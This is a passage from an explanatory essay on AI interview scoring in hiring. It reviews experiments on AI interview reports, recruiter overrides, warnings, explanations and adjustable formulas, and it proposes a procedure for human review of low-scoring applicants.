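For the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers then randomly divided them between two groups of recruiters. One group saw each applicant's résumé and an automated score for how well its keywords matched the job. The other group also saw the AI interview report. Each recruiter drew up a shortlist, and a hiring manager interviewed the finalists without having seen the reports or knowing which group each finalist came from.

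About 46% of the finalists chosen with the reports passed, compared with 29% of the others. The difference was 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 points. Recruiters with the reports chose people whose résumés scored lower but whose skills the AI had rated higher. Among finalists who had shown those skills in the AI interview, the hiring manager passed about the same share from each group. The benefit therefore seems to come from finding people whose résumés understated their skills.

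The reports also showed that some applicants' résumés overstated their skills. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill, such as the programming language JavaScript, in which the AI rated them "Not Familiar". An outside developer checked 60 transcripts and agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether the applicant had shown a skill at all.

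This second experiment randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for one job to a process with or without the AI interview. Recruiters picked 35 finalists from each group. Nineteen finalists passed in the AI group and 12 in the other, a gap of 20 percentage points with a standard error of 11.8. A gap that large could arise by chance, since shuffling the finalists at random produced one at least as big about 15% of the time.

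The second result also mixes several effects. Only a quarter of the applicants whom micro1 invited to the AI interview finished it, and they may have been the most motivated. The AI group also started with far more applicants, which makes it easier to find 35 good ones. In one of the researchers' simulations, this difference alone accounted for 4.5 points.

Both experiments measured success by another interview, and neither tracked how anyone did on the job. Two of the four authors work at micro1, which has an interest in the result, though the random assignment and the blind final interview make it harder for that interest to affect the numbers. The researchers regard their estimates as the upper end of what AI interviews can achieve, because résumés are least informative for junior applicants.

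### When the AI asked the questions

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications in three months, and the researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask its own follow-up questions.

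In every group, a recruiter reviewed the interview and the applicant's scores on a language and reasoning test, then decided whether to offer a job. The AI collected the answers but didn't rate them, so recruiters had no AI verdict on the interview to overrule. These are the results for the two groups without a choice:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
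| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 |

In relative terms, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more job starts and 17% more people still in the job after a month. With so many applicants, each of these differences is very unlikely to be due to chance.

AI interviews led to more people starting work, and about 82% of starters in both groups were still there a month later. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from Jabarian's own business school, gets this slightly wrong by reporting that starters from the AI group were 6% more likely to stay. In the paper, that figure refers to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never turned up.

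Leniency toward interviews they hadn't conducted probably doesn't fully explain why recruiters made more offers. They did rate the AI's interviews higher, at 2.01 on average on a three-point scale compared with 1.90 for their own. But if leniency were the only reason, the additional hires should have dropped out more often, and they didn't. In a revised version from September 2026, Jabarian and Henkel also report that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

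A better explanation is that the AI gathered more useful information. Its interviews covered 6.8 of the 14 possible topics on average, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters, who more often ended an interview early. In a survey, 61% of the recruiters had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse, and 48% had predicted lower retention.

Recruiters also weighed the scores differently depending on who had done the interview. Among applicants who came to a recruitment site in person, an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points if a recruiter had done the interview, but by only 7 if the AI had. The same increase in the language test score seemed to matter more after an AI interview, raising the chance of an offer by about 14 points compared with 11.5, though this difference was only borderline significant with all the adjustments.

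Jabarian and Henkel conclude that recruiters rely less on an interview when the AI has conducted it. These recruiters had met the applicants they interviewed themselves but had only a recording and transcript of the others, so they may trust a conversation more than a recording rather than distrust AI. If so, a recruiter reviewing Leila's video might also rely more on whatever test scores she has. The experiment can't show whether giving the interview less weight led to better or worse hires.

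PSG supplied the data but had no say in the analysis. After the experiment Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there.

### Useful information and useful overrides

Employers could easily read these experiments as evidence that keeping a person in charge works. They do show that people can hire well with information from an AI interview. To see why this says little about overrides, it helps to separate two comparisons:

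value of information = result when recruiters see it and decide − result when they decide without it

value of overrides = result when recruiters see the score and decide − result when the employer always follows the score

The experiment with the AI interview reports gives both pass rates for the first comparison, 46% and 29%. It has no group for the second, because nobody sent the applicants with the highest AI scores straight to the hiring manager. If 40% of those applicants would have passed, the recruiters' judgement raised the pass rate by 6 percentage points. If 55% would have passed, their judgement lowered it by 9 points, but the report would still look like a success because 46% is higher than 29%.

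Aka and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate what the report contained from how recruiters responded to it. In their second experiment, the software also marked 287 applicants as having passed the AI interview. Recruiters could shortlist anyone but concentrated on these applicants, so there were probably few overrides to study. Recruiters who left most of the interview videos unopened would also have had little new evidence for an override.

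Of the three studies, only the job-test study covers both comparisons. Introducing the test lengthened job stays by 26% even though recruiters could ignore it, and that gain is the value of the information. The results on exceptions suggest that recruiters would have gained more by ignoring the test less often. But only the first result comes close to an experiment, because nobody randomly assigned recruiters to make more or fewer exceptions.

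Nor does the comparison of software with human evaluators by Avery and colleagues settle the matter, because the evaluators never saw the scores.

### An experiment on overrides

A good experiment would concentrate on the cases where the recruiter and the software disagree. Suppose both would hire the same nine people for ten jobs, but the recruiter wants Leila for the last one and the software ranks Omar higher. The nine others reveal nothing about overrides. If the employer tosses a coin to choose between Leila and Omar, does the same for hundreds of similar disputes and then follows everyone at work, it can compare the recruiters' choices with the software's:

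value of overrides = share of jobs in dispute × (average result for recruiters' choices − average result for software's choices)

If recruiters override the scores for 10% of jobs, and the people they choose are 5 percentage points less likely to stay six months than the candidates the scores favored, the employer's overall six-month retention falls by half a percentage point. An employer could reasonably accept that in return for other benefits of human review.

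The coin toss has a precedent in an experiment described in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020), in which a large company let an algorithm randomly override experienced résumé screeners' choices for software engineering jobs. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, the algorithm selected candidates better than the human reviewers did. However, the algorithm overruled people who had already decided. Recruiters who have seen a score and still disagree with it may have better reasons for their choices.

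The employer would need about 1,560 people chosen by each side, or roughly 3,100 disputes, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55% in six-month retention. If recruiters dispute one job in ten, it would have to fill 31,000 jobs. A single retailer would struggle to do that, but the vendor in the job-test study had records of 91,000 people hired after its test was introduced.

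Using a coin flip to decide whether the software's choice overrules the recruiter's could also count as an automated decision under European law. Employers could avoid this by sending both Leila and Omar to a final interview with a manager who doesn't know which of them the software picked. That would be quicker and cheaper, but it would test how well they interview rather than how well they work.

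Whichever version employers chose, they would have to include applicants below any score threshold, or recruiters could never dispute the lowest scores. They should also record why each recruiter disagreed with a score, because an average across all overrides could hide a difference between overrides that correct for a bad transcript and those based on a feeling.

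## Which ways of organising review work better

Employers can't wait for such an experiment before organising review. Researchers have tested some of the usual advice, such as warning recruiters about errors or explaining the scores to them, but with résumés and exam predictions rather than personality scores from video. The case for other measures, such as checking a random sample of low scorers, rests mostly on arithmetic.

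### Warnings and reminders

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested three remedies together. The 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, played HR professionals choosing five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard scored each applicant's suitability for the job, based partly on personality.

The researchers built three errors into each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' own pages.

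One group got basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that its members should check all relevant information before deciding. A third group read that European law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| Instructions | Detail pages opened, first job | Right picks out of 5, first job | Right picks out of 5, second job |
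|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Reminder of responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The warning led to some extra checking. Warned participants opened nearly twice as many detail pages for the first job, and for the second they spent longer reading applicants' answers to personality questions. But only four of the 18 measures of checking clearly rose, and the differences in correct choices could easily be due to chance. The warned group still rated their own decisions higher (4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7). Recruiters asked by their employer whether a warning had helped might therefore say yes even if their choices had not improved.

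The task was probably too easy to show whether a warning helps, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. People who opened more of the applicants' pages chose better, so a warning might help more when the errors are harder to find. But it may simply be that careful people both open more pages and choose better.

The reminder made participants feel more responsible but didn't make them check more. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people may do better when they are held accountable for how they decide rather than for the result. They also point out that anyone in an experiment expects some kind of evaluation. The finding is weak evidence against requiring written reasons, because participants expected to explain themselves but never had to.

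The third remedy was a more detailed display. Some participants saw one matching percentage per applicant, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw separate ratings spent longer on the first page but didn't make better picks. Kupfer and colleagues still advise employers to avoid single overall scores, which goes further than their results.

### Why explanations didn't protect people

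A recruiter who could see why the software gave Leila a 2 might notice that the reason was bad. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* tested this idea in five experiments with 1,403 students and HR employees. Participants judged 16 two-page résumés against a list of requirements for a quality manager at a car company. Half of the applicants were suitable, and the advice was right 75% of the time.

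| Experiment | Right without advice | Right after correct advice | Right after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no explanations | 68% | 73% | 58% |
| HR employees, no explanations | 68% | 71% | 56% |
| Students, some saw highlighted words | 71% | 78% | 61% |
| The same with no time limit | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Students, some saw bar charts | 72% | 77% | 63% |

The HR employees gained about 3 percentage points from correct advice and lost about 12 from wrong advice. Because three-quarters of the advice was correct, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

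In the third and fourth experiments, some participants saw text in which darker colours marked the words that had most influenced the software's advice. In the fifth, some saw a bar for each requirement, green if the applicant fully met it and red if not. The bars should have made some errors obvious, since an applicant who fully meets every requirement can't be unsuitable. Neither kind of explanation significantly reduced participants' reliance on wrong advice, and the bars made them more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong.

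Cecil and colleagues, who ran the experiments, suspect that the advice works as an anchor and draws attention to whatever fits it. Highlighting may also take too much effort to interpret. Neither removing the time limit nor using the simpler charts solved the problem, although the experiment without a time limit had only 143 participants and could have missed a small benefit. Explanations probably also fail because they give the software's reasons but leave the recruiter to check whether they are true. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, wrong suggestions also misled people whether they came as bare labels, with written reasoning or with highlighted text.

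Fluent reasoning from an AI can even make people neglect what they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people decide whom to hire from ratings of education and experience. In the second half of the task, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which stood for an impression from meeting the candidate. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.

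The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when participants saw only the AI's recommendation. The gain fell to 16.2 points when they also saw a short version of its reasoning and to 15.0 with a long version. But the researchers had made personality fit the most valuable of the three ratings. A real recruiter's impression of someone's personality may be worth much less, in which case neglecting it would do less harm.

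Some kinds of explanation could still help despite these results. An explanation that links to the moment in the video when Leila talks about the market stall gives the recruiter something to check. But a written paragraph about Leila's adaptability may mostly make her score of 2 more persuasive.

### Rating the interview before seeing the score

A recruiter could rate Leila's answers first and look at the score afterwards. The best evidence that the order matters comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), in which people predicted American students' maths results as percentiles. People who saw a statistical model's forecast before making their own differed from it by 8 points on average, compared with 19 points for those who forecast without seeing it.

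People shift their judgements towards a number they see first. In this task that helped, because the model was more accurate than they were and kept them from making very large errors. Having recruiters rate candidates before seeing the score is worth the effort only if their independent judgement contains something the score lacks.

Deciding first gives reviewers limited protection from the AI's influence once they see the score. Participants in the personality-fit experiment always decided alone first, and the AI's reasoning still swayed them. In the earlier experiment with recorded self-introductions, people who chose before seeing the ranking were more satisfied with their decisions, but they didn't choose significantly better.

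The surer benefit of having reviewers judge a candidate before seeing the score is a record of the score's influence. For this reason, workers in the image-classification experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) chose an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* points out that cases where the first judgement already matches the advice don't show whether the person relied on it, so an employer has to look at the cases where the two differed.

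### Letting people change the score a little

Dietvorst and colleagues wanted to know why people refuse to use a good model once they learn it makes mistakes. One theory is that people know a model will always make some errors but believe a person could get everything right. Letting them step in when the model looks wrong might make its errors easier to accept.

The participants knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. In the first study, 32% chose to use it when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 points. The size of the allowed adjustment made little difference in a second study of 816 people, where 71% chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 points and 68% when they could adjust them by only 2, compared with 47% when they couldn't change them.

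Permission to adjust improved accuracy because more people used the model. Whether the adjustments themselves helped is a separate question, which the third study came closer to answering. After some practice, 818 participants chose a method for a second round of forecasts:

| Method | Average error in percentile points |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 points | 17.9 |
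| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |

Limited adjustment did about as well as no adjustment, and free adjustment did worse. People chose their own method, so some of these gaps may reflect differences between the people who chose each one. But in the first round, the researchers assigned the methods at random, and the model alone also did better than free adjustment.

Recruiters rarely choose their employer's software, but they can quietly ignore it. Letting them adjust its scores slightly might make them less likely to do so. Suppose the retailer lets recruiters move a competency score by 0.4 points, a tenth of the range of its five-point scale. Leila's adaptability score could then rise from 2 to 2.4, making her overall score (4 + 4 + 2 × 2.4) / 4 = 3.2, just enough to pass the threshold.

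The same limit would make no sense if the transcript had garbled her answer and she deserved a 4. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may improve accuracy when people have important information that the model lacks. A sensible rule would limit adjustments based on impressions but allow recruiters to fully correct errors they can point to. Their studies didn't test a rule like this.

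### Putting the recruiter's rating into a formula

*The Effects of Autonomy in Mechanical Prediction on Perceived Stakeholder Perceptions*, a 2022 conference poster by Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, reports the most relevant test of a fixed formula. The researchers recruited 269 people online who had experience of hiring decisions. Each predicted the job performance of 40 applicants from an ability test, a conscientiousness test and an interviewer's rating. The conscientiousness scores didn't come from video, but few other experiments on this question include a personality score.

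| How participants made predictions | Average correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Own judgement | 0.16 |
| Adjusted a formula's predictions | 0.28 |
| Chose the formula's weights themselves | 0.31 |
| Used a prescribed formula unchanged | 0.36 |

Every method that used a formula beat unaided judgement, and the less people interfered, the better the predictions were. The interviewer's rating was one of the formula's inputs, so the result supports giving the recruiter's rating a fixed weight, as in the earlier example with two ratings, rather than ignoring it.

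People dislike the prescribed formula. Participants who kept some control thought that others would see them as more competent and more in charge of the decision. Letting people choose the weights may therefore be a good compromise, since it kept three-quarters of the formula's gain over unaided judgement. Training people to trust formulas seems less promising, because Neumann reports in a thesis summary published by IOPS, a Dutch graduate school for psychometrics, that the effect didn't last long.

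### One way to organise the review

Suppose the retailer has 1,000 applicants, and the software puts 330 of them in the bottom band. Each recording takes ten minutes to watch and another five to rate. The procedure below combines the measures that look most useful and would take about 57 hours, compared with 250 hours for having someone watch and rate every recording.

Before sending any rejections, the retailer randomly selects 60 of the 330 low scorers whose videos nobody would otherwise watch and mixes them with 30 applicants from the other bands. A recruiter rates all 90 without knowing their scores or bands. A colleague then rates any low scorers the recruiter would have shortlisted, because one person's rating contains a lot of error.

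If the two agree on three of the 60, the best estimate is that the software would have wrongly rejected about 16 of the 330, though the true number could be from about 5 to more than 40. Even if they find nobody, it could have wrongly rejected as many as 14. If the result is bad, the retailer should watch the other 270 recordings before rejecting anyone, which would take another 68 hours. Those 270 rejections don't legally become human decisions just because the result is good.

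Next, the recruiter rates the 100 applicants who are near the threshold or in the running for the shortlist, again before seeing their scores. She then sees the scores and replays the answers on which she and the software differ by more than a point. She looks for a specific fault and chooses her reason from a few options, such as a bad transcript, a misapplied standard, outside information or a general impression.

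If there is a documented fault, only the recruiter's rating counts. Otherwise a formula combines both ratings, using weights the retailer set in advance. If the software counts for two-thirds, Leila's 2 from the software and 4 from the recruiter combine to about 2.7, and her overall score rises to 3.3. If the transcript was wrong, her rating is the recruiter's 4.

The retailer could also test whether its recruiters notice wrong scores. Kupfer and colleagues suggest programming deliberate errors into the software and telling people when they miss one. In studies of industrial process control, people who had experienced a system's errors in training relied on it less afterwards. To avoid harming real applicants, the retailer could use ten recordings from an earlier vacancy and alter their scores.

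Finally, the software logs each first rating, automated score, final result and reason, and later adds how the people hired did in the job. The retailer can then compare people it hired because of an override with people whose scores only just passed. The comparison is rough, because recruiters choose whom to override for, and collecting enough cases takes years. But it could show, for example, that overrides for bad transcripts turn out better than overrides for general impressions. The retailer can also use the log to check whom overrides favour, which the Joint Research Centre's recommendations support.

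| Step | What it could reveal | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind sample of low scorers, with second ratings for about ten | Good applicants the software would reject | 25 hours | These experiments don't test it |
| Rating 100 applicants before seeing scores | How far the score changes the recruiter's mind | 25 hours | Good for measuring influence, weak for better choices |
| Replaying 20 disputed interviews and recording reasons | Specific faults | 4 hours | Weak; announcing a justification changed nothing |
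| Combining ratings by formula | How much the recruiter's rating changes the result | Minutes, once set up | The strongest, though not from video scores |
| Ten altered scores | The share of wrong scores the recruiter catches | 2.5 hours | Some from process control |
| Override log | Whether overrides work out, and for whom | A day or so of analysis a year | These experiments don't test it |

Logging overrides could also change how recruiters use them. *Barriers to AI Adoption* notes that employees care how others see them because promotion and dismissal can depend on it. A recruiter who knows her manager counts overrides may make a few for show or stop making them.

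### Leaving the scores alone

Some employers may prefer to forbid overrides and spend the 57 hours on auditing the software. The results for prescribed formulas support this choice, as does the experiment in which recruiters lowered the accuracy of software that was right 85% of the time. An audit can also find problems that no single reviewer could, such as the 3-point bias against women on a 100-point scale in the earlier example. An auditor who compared the software's scores with careful human ratings for about 390 men and 390 women would have an 80% chance of detecting that bias, if the differences between score and rating have a standard deviation of 15 points. The vendor could then fix the model for everyone at once.

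A product that predicts well overall still needs this check. Deeper Signals, an assessment vendor, reports that when Stockdale, Hickman and Liu (2026) had language models score job interviews, the gaps between groups were often larger than in human ratings. An audit that relies on human ratings will miss any bias the raters share with the software.

The best reply to the auditors is that an audit can't correct an individual error. Suppose an audit finds that bad transcripts seriously distort 2% of scores. That may be a respectable rate for the product, but it means 20 of the retailer's 1,000 applicants. If Leila is one of them, the audit doesn't identify the other 19, and fixing the transcription program next quarter would be too late for her application.

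*Hiring Algorithms and Choice* draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's work on the value of choice. It argues that employers shouldn't replace interviews entirely, however good algorithms become, because interviews have value apart from predicting performance. This seems to support keeping the hiring manager's live interview more than it supports letting a recruiter change an adaptability score.

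The auditors are probably right about overrides based on impressions but wrong about those that correct faults. Faults are hard to find without watching every recording. A vendor could flag recordings where the speech-to-text program gave many words low confidence scores, and a person could review those whatever the candidates' personality scores. That might still miss a single wrong word transcribed with high confidence, such as "hated" for "aided". Leila would spot that mistake at once if the retailer showed her the transcript before rejecting her.
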